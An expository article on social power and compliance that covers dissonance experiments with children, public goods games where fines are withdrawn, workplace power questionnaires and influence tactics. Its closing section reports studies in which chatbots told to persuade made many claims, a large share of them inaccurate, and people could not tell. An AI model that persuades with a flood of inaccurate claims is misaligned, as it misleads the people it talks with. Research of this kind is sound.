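Aronson and Carlsmith explained their result with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people find it unpleasant to hold two beliefs that don't fit together, and they reduce the discomfort by changing one of the beliefs or adding others. A child who leaves an attractive toy alone knows that she likes it and also that she isn't playing with it. A severe threat gives her an excellent reason for this, but after a mild one her reason is weaker, and she can make up for it by deciding that the toy isn't much fun.

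Festinger and Carlsmith put the idea as a ratio in 1959. D stands for all the considerations that clash with what a person has done, and C for all those that support it:

dissonance increases with D ÷ (D + C)

Suppose a child's liking for the toy has a weight of 6, which is D. If a mild threat has a weight of 7, the ratio is 6 ÷ 13, or 0.46. A severe threat with a weight of 24 lowers it to 6 ÷ 30, or 0.20. A threat with a weight of 3 would raise the ratio to 0.67, but it would be too weak to stop the child, who would play with the toy and have no obedience to justify. Dissonance is therefore greatest when the threat is just strong enough to stop the child. The weights are invented, but Festinger and Carlsmith drew the same conclusion about threats and rewards.

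Their own experiment used rewards. As Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe it in *Cognitive Dissonance*, participants did a boring task and some then told the next person that it was interesting. Those who received $1 for this lie later found the task more interesting than those who received $20. In Kelman's comic-book experiment, weak pressure also changed opinions more than strong pressure did.

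If the theory is right, a manager who wants the bookkeeper to like the new system should use the smallest threat that will make her switch. That would be hard in practice, because the manager doesn't know exactly how much she dislikes the system, and a threat that is slightly too small achieves nothing. A manager who wants to be sure of compliance will therefore tend to use a threat so large that she switches without coming to like the system.

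The toy experiment also has an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. OpenTextBC's *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* suggests that the children may have been unsure how much they liked the toy and worked it out from their own behavior. A child who left the toy alone after only a mild threat might conclude that she didn't want it much, while a child who heard a severe threat can't draw that conclusion. Both explanations predict the same rankings, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

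### Several weeks later

Each child came back for a second session about 45 days later, so Aronson and Carlsmith could check whether the first threat had a lasting effect. The children ranked the toys again before the experimenter made the other threat. Of the 11 children who had first heard the mild threat, five now ranked the forbidden toy lower and one ranked it higher. Of the 11 who had first heard the severe threat, two ranked it lower and three ranked it higher.

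The difference was in the direction dissonance theory predicts but was not statistically significant. Some of the falls probably mean little, because a toy in second place can rise only one place but fall three. Aronson and Carlsmith had not expected much from a single mild threat, which they called a tiny fraction of a child's life. They thought it would take consistently mild threats over a long period to make a child dislike something more or less permanently.

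They also suggested that mild threats might make children less aggressive in the long run, and pointed to studies in which parents who punished aggression severely had more aggressive children. These studies are weak evidence for the idea, because aggressive children may provoke their parents into punishing them more severely.

A follow-up by Freedman, *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), measured children's behavior rather than their rankings of toys. Children again heard a strong or mild threat about a very desirable toy before an experimenter left them alone with it. Those who resisted had another chance to play with the toy several weeks later, when the threat no longer applied. According to OpenTextBC, the mild threat still had an effect at that point.

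This is a better test of whether compliance lasts, because the children could now play with the toy without being punished. But Freedman gave the second chance only to children who had obeyed the first time. If the weak threat stopped fewer children than the strong one, those left in the weak-threat group may have been unusually obedient or may never have cared much for the toy. They would then have been more likely to leave it alone later, regardless of the threat's effect.

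### Paying more for university

Dissonance researchers later turned from rewards and threats to freedom of choice. In the most common procedure, students write an essay against their own opinion. Some are just told to write it, while others are first told they can refuse. A student who follows an instruction can blame the instruction, but one who freely agreed has no such excuse and should feel more pressure to change her opinion. Many small experiments found that free choice did produce more change.

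*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It was based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations with only ten students per group. The new study was large enough to detect an effect less than a tenth of that size.

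At most of the universities, the students were asked to write arguments for raising tuition fees, an increase few of them wanted. One group was simply told to begin. A second group was told that writing was completely up to them, then agreed aloud and signed a form. A third group was also free to refuse but wrote about other university policies. Most of the students had rated their support for higher fees on a nine-point scale at least a week earlier, and all of them rated it immediately after writing.

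| What students wrote | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Average shift toward higher fees |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for higher fees, as instructed | 4.44 | 0.97 |
| Arguments for higher fees, by choice | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| Arguments about other policies, by choice | 6.91 | 0.47 |

Students who had a choice felt much freer than those who didn't, but their opinions changed by almost the same amount. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11), whereas meta-analyses of earlier experiments had estimated the effect at 0.5 to 0.8. Writing in favor of higher fees did change opinions, by 0.31 standard deviations more than writing about something else.

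These results undermine the idea that people change their minds more when they have less outside pressure to blame for what they did. The dissonance explanation of the toy experiment relies on this idea, so it is now less credible too. The replication is also a warning about small experiments with striking results, such as the toy experiment, which had only 22 children. The man who made the threats also recorded the rankings, so he could have influenced the children's answers without meaning to.

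But the students in the replication who had no choice received only an instruction, with no threat or penalty, which is much less pressure than a severe threat. The replication therefore can't show that the severity of a threat makes no difference. It also can't show whether changes in opinion last, since the students gave their opinions as soon as they finished writing.

The students' task also differed. They had to think of arguments for higher fees, and Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have convinced themselves with those arguments. A child who leaves a toy alone doesn't have to think of arguments against it, so a different process could be involved.

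The results also don't refute Festinger's original theory, which was about inconsistency, not choice. Students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, as the theory predicts. However, among those who argued for higher fees by choice, the most uncomfortable students were the least favorable to the increase afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the theory's claim that discomfort makes people change their minds. But the students rated their feelings last, so those who changed their minds may have already relieved their discomfort by then.

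Some critics still believe that choice matters. Buttlar and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Pauer, Linne and Erb, who found that students who *felt* freer changed their opinions more. But students rated their freedom after giving their opinions, so those who had warmed to the fee increase may have remembered the essay as more voluntary. Critics have also suggested that a formal choice means less to people who constantly click "accept" on cookie notices. The replication team replied that nobody had derived these explanations from the theory beforehand.

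### When a group no longer faces a fine

A child alone with a toy has to think only about the toy and the threat, but what a person in a group does after a penalty ends may also depend on what she expects the others to do.

Researchers usually study this with a public goods game. In one version, each of four players gets 20 points per round and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among the players. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 40 points, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 50. Each player earns more by keeping points, whatever the others do, although the group earns most when everyone contributes everything.

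A large enough fine for low contributions removes this temptation, but it can also change what players think of each other. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Undermining trust and cooperation* with a design they developed called "Removing The Sanction", in which some groups play with a penalty that the experimenter later removes, and others never have one. In three experiments, people who had played with the penalty trusted other members less to cooperate of their own accord. The penalty also reduced cooperation when trust had been high at first. The explanation resembles the one for Strickland's two workers. A player who sees others contribute under threat of a fine can attribute their contributions to the fine, and so has no reason to expect them to continue after the fine is removed.

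A penalty may affect people's expectations even if it costs them nothing. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, gave 124 students in Leiden ten chips each and told them that they were in groups of four. A group would receive a bonus of 60 guilders if its members together contributed at least 30 chips. In groups with a fine, students earned 1.25 guilders for each chip they kept and paid a fine of 0.25, which left them with the same 1 guilder per chip as students in groups without a fine.

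Even so, students who had played with the fine were more pessimistic about their group's chances of earning the bonus. They strongly supported having a fine in future, whether they had heard that their group had succeeded, heard that it had failed, or heard neither. Students who had played without a fine were reluctant to introduce one unless they had heard that their group had failed. Having a fine can therefore make people want to keep it, and a group that keeps it may never find out whether it could manage without it.

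### Fading or lasting harm

Experiments that remove a penalty can test two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that cooperation fades when the penalty ends. The other is that the penalty leaves people less cooperative than if they had never faced it. If only the first claim is true, a manager who introduces a fine and later drops it gains some cooperation for a while and loses nothing afterwards. If the second is also true, the manager might have done better not to introduce the fine.

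A drop in contributions after a penalty ends is by itself only weak evidence that the penalty's effect fades, because contributions in these games often decline over time anyway. It is not evidence of lasting harm. To test for that, researchers have to compare the group with one that never had a penalty.

Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, expected bonuses and fines to do lasting harm to cooperation. They took the idea partly from Richard Titmuss, who argued in 1970 that paying blood donors had made people less altruistic. In their first experiment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in groups of four, and each had ten points per round. In some groups the largest contributor received a bonus, and in others anyone who contributed fewer than five points paid a fine. When the bonuses and fines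 ended after five rounds, average contributions fell from 5.55 to 3.86. Groups that had never had either contributed 5.34 in the same later rounds, which supports the claims that cooperation falls when incentives end and that it falls below the level it would have had without them.

The second experiment supports only one of them. Chen and colleagues asked 128 students at an American university to imagine working from home for a company that translated web pages. Each day they divided ten hours between a group project and their own projects. In the second of three weeks, some groups had a fine for the lowest contributor or a bonus for the highest. Others received an email from their supervisor explaining the conflict between individual and group interests, stressing the importance of group work and expressing confidence in unselfish members.

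| Average hours per day for the group | Week 1 (before) | Week 2 (during) | Week 3 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3.89 | 5.96 | 2.63 |
| Bonus | 5.00 | 6.12 | 3.50 |
| Moral appeal | 5.34 | 6.28 | 5.01 |
| None of these | 4.89 | 4.58 | 3.03 |

The fines and bonuses lost their effect when they ended. Taken together, the groups that had had them contributed 3.07 hours in the third week, almost the same as the 3.03 hours in groups that never had them. These groups also finished below their own first-week average of 4.45 hours, which Chen and colleagues counted as partial support for lasting harm. But the groups without any fine, bonus or appeal fell further, from 4.89 to 3.03 hours, so the decline is not evidence that the fines and bonuses did harm.

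The moral appeal looks more durable, but the evidence for this is weak. There were only eight groups of each kind, and the difference between 5.01 and 3.03 hours in the third week was not significant at the usual level (p < 0.10). The groups that received the appeal had also contributed slightly more from the beginning.

Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can really withdraw an appeal, because people remember it. A manager can cancel a fine but not a reason the bookkeeper already has, which is the advantage Raven claimed for informational power. But the email also appealed to a sense of duty and expressed approval of cooperative people, so it combined several bases of power. The experiment can't show which part had the effect, if any did.

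Chen and colleagues also asked the students how much they trusted other members of their group. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.98 in groups with a fine or bonus, 3.34 in groups with no intervention and 3.72 in groups that received the appeal. The significant difference was between the fine-or-bonus groups and the other two combined, so some of it may be due to the appeal raising trust rather than sanctions lowering it.

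### A fine of twelve points

Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) wanted to know why Chen's first experiment had found lasting harm when most others had not. An earlier experiment of theirs had found no lasting harm, but its participants had played some rounds without a fine first. Those participants may have seen each other contribute freely, and so kept some trust when the fine ended. In the new experiment, Mizuno and Shimizu therefore imposed the fine from the start, as in Chen's experiment. They also used only punishment, whereas Chen and colleagues had combined it with rewards.

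Two hundred students at a Japanese university played the version of the game with 20 points per round. In half the groups, anyone who contributed fewer than 10 points lost 12 points. The fine ended after five rounds, and the students played another five without it.

| Average contribution out of 20 | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine in the first five rounds only | 14.12 | 7.67 |
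| Never a fine | 8.51 | 5.72 |
| Difference | 5.61 | 1.95 |

While the fine was in force, students contributed about four points more than they needed to avoid it. After it was withdrawn, their contributions fell by nearly half. Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, since contributions also dropped by 2.79 points in the groups that never had a fine. But the fined groups' lead over those groups shrank from 5.61 points to 1.95, which is good evidence that the fine's effect faded. The remaining lead was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.13).

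The groups that had faced the fine still contributed slightly more than the others, so there was no sign of lasting harm. The confidence interval includes a shortfall of only about half a point, so any lasting damage the fine did to cooperation in these groups was small.

The advantage didn't disappear at once, either. In the first round without the fine, average contributions were around 10 points in the groups that had just lost it and between 7 and 8 in the others. Mizuno and Shimizu suggest that a fine may strengthen the norm against contributing too little, which may offset the damage to trust. Their experiment didn't measure that norm, so the suggestion is untested.

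The results may also differ because Mizuno and Shimizu's students were less cooperative to begin with. Without a fine, they contributed only 28% of their points in the later rounds, compared with just over half in Chen's first experiment. A fine can't reduce willingness much among people who already contribute little voluntarily. This would fit Mulder and colleagues' finding that a penalty reduced cooperation where trust had been high. A manager might therefore do more damage by introducing fines in a team that already shares its work willingly than in one where everybody shirks.

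### Giving trust as the reason

When the Danish government lifted most of its COVID-19 restrictions in 2021, it said it trusted citizens to act responsibly. Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions*, tested whether such a statement can keep people cooperating. They ran five online experiments with a total of 2,823 Americans, who all first played a round of a public goods game with some form of punishment.

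Before the next round, the researchers removed the punishment. They told some participants that this was because "we trust that most people invest sufficiently", and told others that they did *not* trust most people to do so. In most of the experiments, they gave another group no reason. Across the four main experiments, participants who heard the message of trust contributed about 25% more on average than those who heard no reason.

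Saying nothing when a punishment ended was about as bad for cooperation as expressing distrust. Posten and colleagues think that people who have lived with a punishment assume others will stop cooperating when it ends, unless someone tells them otherwise. The message of trust worked whether the punishment had come from a central authority, an outsider or another member of the group. In one experiment, it also worked when the participant with the power to punish sent it instead of the researchers.

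Another experiment compared the message, a sentence from the authority, with keeping the punishment in place. In the second round, contributions were about equally high in both groups. When the researchers then removed the punishment from the group that still faced it, without giving a reason, that group's contributions fell below those of participants who had heard the message a round earlier.

This influence doesn't rely on reward or coercion, because the participants who heard the message gained nothing by pleasing the researchers. They may have felt obliged to live up to the trust, which would be a form of legitimate power. They may also have thought the researchers knew how people usually behave from having seen many people play, which would be expert power. Either way, the effect should depend on what the target thinks of the authority, so a manager whom nobody believes would probably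 achieve little by saying the same thing.

Posten and colleagues think the message worked as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who expect others to contribute do so themselves. Participants who heard it reported more trust in the other players. But at least in the first experiment, they reported this after deciding how much to contribute, so some may have been justifying that decision.

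The conditions also favored the message. Participants played with different people each round and learned nothing about what others had earned until the end of the study, so they could not discover that the trust was misplaced. Employees would soon notice if their colleagues stopped doing their share. The longest experiment had only one more round after the message first took effect, too few to show whether cooperation would survive such a discovery.

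All the participants started with a punishment, so these experiments can't test for lasting harm. The message may have repaired trust that the punishment damaged, or it may encourage people to contribute regardless of what happened before. Giving the same message to groups that had never faced punishment would help separate these explanations.

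## Measuring the bases of power in workplaces

Most research on power at work relies on questionnaires, in which employees describe their manager's power and say how satisfied they are, because few firms would let researchers choose which employees a manager threatens and which the manager reasons with. Experimenters can decide who faces a fine and when it ends, but their participants are often strangers who part within the hour, while employees may work for the same manager for years.

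### Ranking five reasons to obey

Many later researchers borrowed their questions from *Control, performance, and satisfaction*, a 1966 study of 656 salesmen in 36 branch offices of one firm. In the most effective offices, managers relied relatively more on expert and referent power than on legitimate, reward and coercive power. The salesmen in these offices were more satisfied with their manager and performed better than average.

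The borrowed questions measured only the relative importance of each base. They gave employees one statement per base and asked them to rank the statements by importance as reasons for doing what the manager wanted. In a 1985 review, Podsakoff and Schriesheim criticized this method because one base can't rise in a ranking unless another falls. Suppose a bookkeeper ranks her reasons in January and again in June, with five points for the top reason and one for the last. Between the two dates, her manager gains the authority to dismiss people, and nothing else changes. If coercion rises in her June ranking, another base must lose points, even though the manager has lost no power.

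| Base | Actual strength, January | Points, January | Actual strength, June | Points, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Referent | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Reward | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Coercive | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The bookkeeper trusts the manager's knowledge as much in June as in January, but the manager's score for expert power has fallen by a point, as have the scores for the other three bases. A researcher might wrongly conclude that threats had reduced her respect for the manager.

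The points always add up to 15, so whatever one base gains must come from the other four. Even if the five bases were unrelated, their points would have an average correlation of −0.25. If the points for each base vary equally between employees, the five bases' correlations with any outcome, such as satisfaction or performance, must add up to zero. If expert and referent power each had a correlation of 0.30 with satisfaction, the other three would then have to average −0.20, even if reward, coercive and legitimate power had no effect on satisfaction.

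Rankings also don't show how much power a manager has. An employee whose reasons for complying have strengths of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 gives the same ranking as one whose reasons have strengths of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Employees also may not rank honestly, since it's more flattering to say that you respect your manager's judgment than that you're afraid of being fired.

### Four statements for each base

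To avoid these problems, Hinkin and Schriesheim (1989), in *Development and Application of New Scales*, wrote several statements for each base and tested them on three samples. Their questionnaire has 20 statements, four per base, such as "My supervisor can increase my pay level." Employees rate how much they agree with each statement on a five-point scale. Each base is scored separately, from 4 to 20, so a manager can now score high on all five bases or low on all five.

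Using four statements also reduces the damage when someone misreads one of them. Researchers usually report the consistency of a scale as Cronbach's alpha, which for four statements with an average correlation of r between them is roughly:

alpha = 4r ÷ (1 + 3r)

Wood (2013), in *Fight the Power*, gave the questionnaire to 144 students at a Canadian university and found an alpha of 0.80 for reward power. That corresponds to an average correlation of 0.50 between the reward statements, so any one of them alone would have been a much noisier measure.

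The questionnaire, however, does not separate informational power from expert power, because Hinkin and Schriesheim define expert power as the ability to give someone "information, knowledge, or expertise". A bookkeeper who has checked the figures on lost invoices and one who takes the manager's word for them could therefore give the same answers. Raven expected only the first to keep using the new computer system after losing faith in the manager.

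### Thirty-three reasons for complying

Raven, Schwarzwald and Koslowsky published a questionnaire in 1998 that does separate the two. Their Interpersonal Power Inventory covers 11 bases: expert, referent and informational power, the personal and impersonal forms of reward and coercion, and four kinds of legitimate power. Employees imagine a time when they did what their supervisor asked, then rate 33 possible reasons on a seven-point scale. One of the reasons is "My supervisor probably knew more about the job than I did."

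Wood's students filled in both questionnaires about a current or recent supervisor. If the two questionnaires measure the same bases, students who rate their supervisor high on a base in one should tend to do so in the other.

| Base in the 1989 questionnaire | Correlation with the matching bases in the 1998 inventory |
|---|---|
| Reward | Impersonal reward 0.43, personal reward 0.14 |
| Coercive | Impersonal coercion 0.35, personal coercion 0.07 |
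| Legitimate | Position 0.21, dependence 0.15, equity 0.12, reciprocity 0.09 |
| Referent | Referent 0.38 |
| Expert | Expert 0.44, informational 0.27 |

These correlations are low for measures that share a name. Some scales correlated more strongly with a scale for a different base than with their counterpart. For example, impersonal coercion in the newer questionnaire had a correlation of 0.41 with reward power in the older one, but only 0.35 with coercive power. Noise in the answers explains only part of the low correlations. Adjusting for the alphas of the two expert scales (0.84 and 0.77) raises their correlation from 0.44 to about 0.55, and the same adjustment raises the correlation between legitimate power and legitimate power of position from 0.21 to about 0.32.

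A more likely explanation is that the questionnaires measure different things. The older one covers what a supervisor can do, while the newer one covers why the employee complied on one occasion. A manager may be able to dismiss the bookkeeper, but she complied because of the figures on lost invoices. She would accurately report high coercive power on the first questionnaire and a low coercive motive on the second. French and Raven themselves drew this distinction between power and influence.

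Wood preferred the older questionnaire because its five scores explained 53% of the variation in a general measure of the supervisor's power, compared with 12% for the inventory's 11 scores. But Wood acknowledged that the general measure resembled the older questionnaire in wording and used the same answer format. It had less in common with the inventory, which asked people to explain one past decision. Wood also thought psychologists should look for new bases to account for the unexplained 47%. The general measure had an alpha of only 0.50, which suggests that about half its variation was noise, so there may have been little left for a new base to explain.

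Among the students' reasons for complying, informational power had the highest average (16.6 on a scale from 3 to 21). Personal and impersonal coercion averaged about 12, the middle of the scale, and only the feeling of owing the supervisor compensation scored lower. Some of these students may have preferred to remember being convinced.

### Hard and soft bases

Researchers often sort the 11 bases into two groups, hard (or harsh) and soft. Peyton and colleagues count legitimate power as hard, along with reward and coercion, but Wood's results suggest a different division. Wood looked for the combination of answers on one questionnaire that best matched a combination of answers on the other. The strongest match (a correlation of 0.64) contrasted reward and coercive power with legitimate, referent and expert power.

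In the inventory, tangible rewards and punishments were on the hard side, while expert, referent and informational power were clearly on the soft side. Personal reward, such as a supervisor's approval, was closer to the soft side. The four kinds of legitimate power were all near the middle, perhaps because a sense of duty can feel like pressure to one employee and like a good reason to another. A study's findings about the effects of "hard power" may therefore depend on whether the researchers classify legitimate power as hard.

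Managers' power also divides into position power, which comes with the job, and personal power, which comes from the manager's own qualities and relationships. In *Power and Influence in Leadership*, Yukl (2013) counts referent and expert power as personal, and legitimate, reward and coercive power as positional. He also counts control over who gets information as position power. A manager who alone sees the sales figures can present them selectively and keep subordinates dependent. Informational power in Raven's sense makes subordinates less dependent, so two questionnaires could both have a scale called "information power" and measure nearly opposite things.

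### Satisfaction, performance and the direction of cause

Yukl calls the research on the effects of leaders' power inconclusive, but he sees some evidence that effective leaders have more expert and referent power than less effective ones and rely more on personal power than on position power. Several studies also found that leaders benefit from at least a moderate amount of position power. Yukl's explanation is that some unpopular rules prevent serious accidents, and a leader who can't enforce them looks weak.

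If a moderate amount of power is best, a correlation can miss the effect, because it measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. Suppose teams score 5 for performance under managers with little coercive power, 8 under those with a moderate amount and 5 under those with a great deal. The correlation between coercive power and performance is zero, although the amount of power makes a large difference.

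In *Social Power Bases*, a meta-analysis, Carson, Carson and Roe (1993) pooled correlations from earlier studies to examine how each base was related to satisfaction with supervision, job satisfaction and performance. They also tested French and Raven's ideas about how one base affects others, such as the idea that giving rewards makes a manager more likable. A model based on these ideas fitted the pooled correlations less well than a revised model that drew on newer research.

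Pooling makes correlations more precise, but it can't show what caused what. Suppose reward power makes employees like their manager (a correlation of 0.5), and liking the manager makes them satisfied (0.6). If rewards affect satisfaction only through liking, the correlation between reward power and satisfaction will be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. But the same three correlations would appear if satisfaction made employees like their manager, and liking the manager made them give generous answers about the rewards.

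When the same person answers every question, their overall opinion of a supervisor may well affect all their answers. In Wood's data, the second-strongest match between the questionnaires (0.51) separated students who rated all the bases high from those who rated them all low. Some supervisors may really have had more power of every kind, but some students may also have given high ratings on everything to a supervisor they admired. If employees do this, their ratings of expert power will correlate with their satisfaction even if the manager's expertise has no effect on anyone.

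Getting performance ratings from the manager avoids this problem, but the manager's power may bias the ratings. Georgesen and Harris (1998), in *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?*, pooled studies of power and performance evaluation and found that people with more power rated others lower and themselves higher. A manager with a lot of coercive power may therefore give employees poor ratings for work that another manager would praise. Kipnis saw the same tendency in his experiment. Sales records or counts of finished work would be safer measures of performance.

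Even when records are accurate, coercion that works can look harmful if managers use it only on slow workers. In an office where ten clerks each process 80 invoices a day and ten others each process 100, a manager might threaten only the slower clerks, who then speed up to 90. A researcher who measures output only after the threats would find that the threatened clerks each process ten fewer invoices a day than the others, and might blame the threats, even though they raised each clerk's output by ten. To detect that increase, the researcher would need figures from before the threats and, preferably, a comparison group of slow clerks whom nobody threatened.

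Satisfaction also doesn't measure whether employees have internalized a change. A bookkeeper may be happy with a manager who pays her a monthly bonus for using a new system, but return to paper in the first month without the bonus. Another may be convinced that the system is better but still dislike the manager who convinced her. The first manager would score higher on a satisfaction survey, although only the second has produced lasting compliance.

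### Commitment, compliance and resistance

Research on influence tactics addresses the quality of compliance more directly. A tactic is what the agent does on a particular occasion, such as giving reasons or making a threat, rather than the base of power behind it. Yukl distinguishes three outcomes. A committed target makes a great effort to carry out the request. A compliant target is willing but apathetic, and does the minimum. A resistant target may refuse, argue, appeal to someone higher up, stall, or pretend to comply while sabotaging the task.

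*Consequences for Managers of Using Single Influence Tactics and Combinations of Tactics* (Falbe and Yukl, 1992) drew on people's descriptions of occasions when someone had tried to influence them at work. The researchers sorted what the person attempting influence had done into nine tactics and classified each outcome. A textbook from Open Education Alberta gives the percentages, and seven of its rows appear here.

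| Tactic | Share of incidents | Resistance | Compliance | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirational appeal (to values or ideals) | 2% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Consultation (asking the target to help plan) | 2% | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| Ingratiation (flattery or friendliness) | 6% | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Rational persuasion (facts and arguments) | 54% | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Pressure (demands or threats) | 6% | 56% | 41% | 3% |
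| Coalition (enlisting other people's support) | 3% | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| Legitimating (citing authority or rules) | 13% | 44% | 56% | 0% |

Pressure succeeded in 44% of attempts, only a little less often than rational persuasion (53%), and the other attempts met resistance. But when the tactics succeeded, rational persuasion produced commitment 43% of the time and pressure only about 7%. This is some of the best workplace evidence that coercion tends to produce grudging compliance.

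The result for legitimating is harder to interpret. Appeals to authority produced plenty of compliance and no commitment, but that doesn't necessarily mean legitimate power works like coercion. Commitment in this research means effort, and someone can do the minimum out of duty whether or not the manager is there to check. Managers may also cite their authority mainly when somebody has questioned it. Most legitimate requests need no such reminder, and a bookkeeper who files an invoice because it's her job probably wouldn't think of the request as an influence attempt.

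Managers choose their tactics to suit the request and the person, so the percentages don't measure the effects of the tactics alone. A manager may turn to pressure after reasoning has failed, or save inspirational appeals for exciting projects. Targets also knew how each incident had ended when they described it, and may have remembered a request they resented as more threatening than it was. The 90% for inspirational appeals comes from only 2% of the incidents.

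Yukl, Kim and Falbe (1996), in *Antecedents of influence outcomes*, accounted for some of these differences by also measuring the agent's power and the content of the request. Each affected the outcome independently of the tactic. People were more likely to be committed when the request was important and enjoyable, and when the agent had strong referent power. Consultation and inspirational appeals again made commitment more likely. However, the data were still descriptions of past incidents by either the agent or the target.

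The broadest evidence comes from *How do I get my way?* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of 49 samples with 8,987 people. Of the 11 tactics studied, only pressure had a negative relationship to outcomes. Six had a positive one, including rational persuasion, consultation, inspirational appeals and ingratiation. Only rational persuasion kept a stable positive relationship regardless of the direction of influence, the setting, how researchers had measured the tactics, and whether the information about tactics and outcomes came from independent sources.

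That check is the best available answer to the objection that a person's mood affects all their answers. It provides stronger evidence for the value of giving reasons than for that of the other tactics. It doesn't show whether the reasons themselves persuaded people, because an argument from a manager known for competence also draws on expert power. It also doesn't rule out the possibility that managers reason with good employees and pressure poor ones.

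Classifying an incident only once can also miss later changes. Yukl quotes Maurer's account of the conductor Leonard Bernstein, who brought Gustav Mahler's symphonies back to the Vienna Philharmonic although the players hated them. Orchestras can punish a conductor they don't respect by playing every note correctly but without spirit, so that no player can be reprimanded. The Vienna players respected Bernstein as a musician and played Mahler beautifully for him. Most of them seem to have eventually come to enjoy the music. In Kelman's terms, Bernstein's influence may have begun as identification and ended as internalization, but the players would have been classified as committed from the start.

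## How AI systems change opinions by supplying information

When a boss persuades an employee, it's hard to tell whether the argument worked because of its content or because the boss made it. A conversation with a chatbot rules out most explanations other than content, because a chatbot can't pay or dismiss anyone, has no official position, and in an experiment plays no further part in the person's life after the conversation ends. Researchers can also change one instruction to the chatbot and measure the effect on people's opinions.

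### Nine minutes of politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk with one of 19 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues. They then exchanged messages, for nine minutes on average, with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the difference between the groups' final ratings measures the model's influence.

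The researchers also varied how the model was told to argue. Models given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 percentage points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. A person who would otherwise have finished at 40 would finish at about 48 with the basic instruction and 51 with the instruction to use facts. The instruction to use facts worked best of all those tested. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening without judgment.

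Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, seven or eight extra claims would account for the whole advantage of the instruction to supply facts. But this is a correlation, and the instruction may also change messages in other ways.

Giving the model information about the participant, such as age, party or reasons for holding an opinion, made it only 0.43 points more persuasive. This may be because a model can already respond to whatever the person writes. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model.

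### More claims and more errors

An AI system with web search rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Changes in training often increased persuasiveness and reduced accuracy too.

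| Change in training or method | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Sending whichever reply a second model predicts will persuade best | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on copies of persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The last two rows are for open models, which anyone can download and modify. The second method made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

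Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations with this combination contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims in an average condition, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. A participant would therefore read about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones, compared with about 4.7 and 0.9 in an average condition.

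The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it became no more persuasive. The errors may come from the number of claims, since a model that has to produce 25 instead of 10 may run out of accurate ones. But if people had checked what they read, models that made more errors should have persuaded them less, and there was little sign of that.

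### Champion debaters against newer models

Developers have since replaced all 19 models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

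| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | 13.9 |

The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and removed its advantage over the coached debaters. They also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well the AI understood them fell about half as much. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from how much information it could deliver in the time available.

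People were poor at judging whether that information was accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

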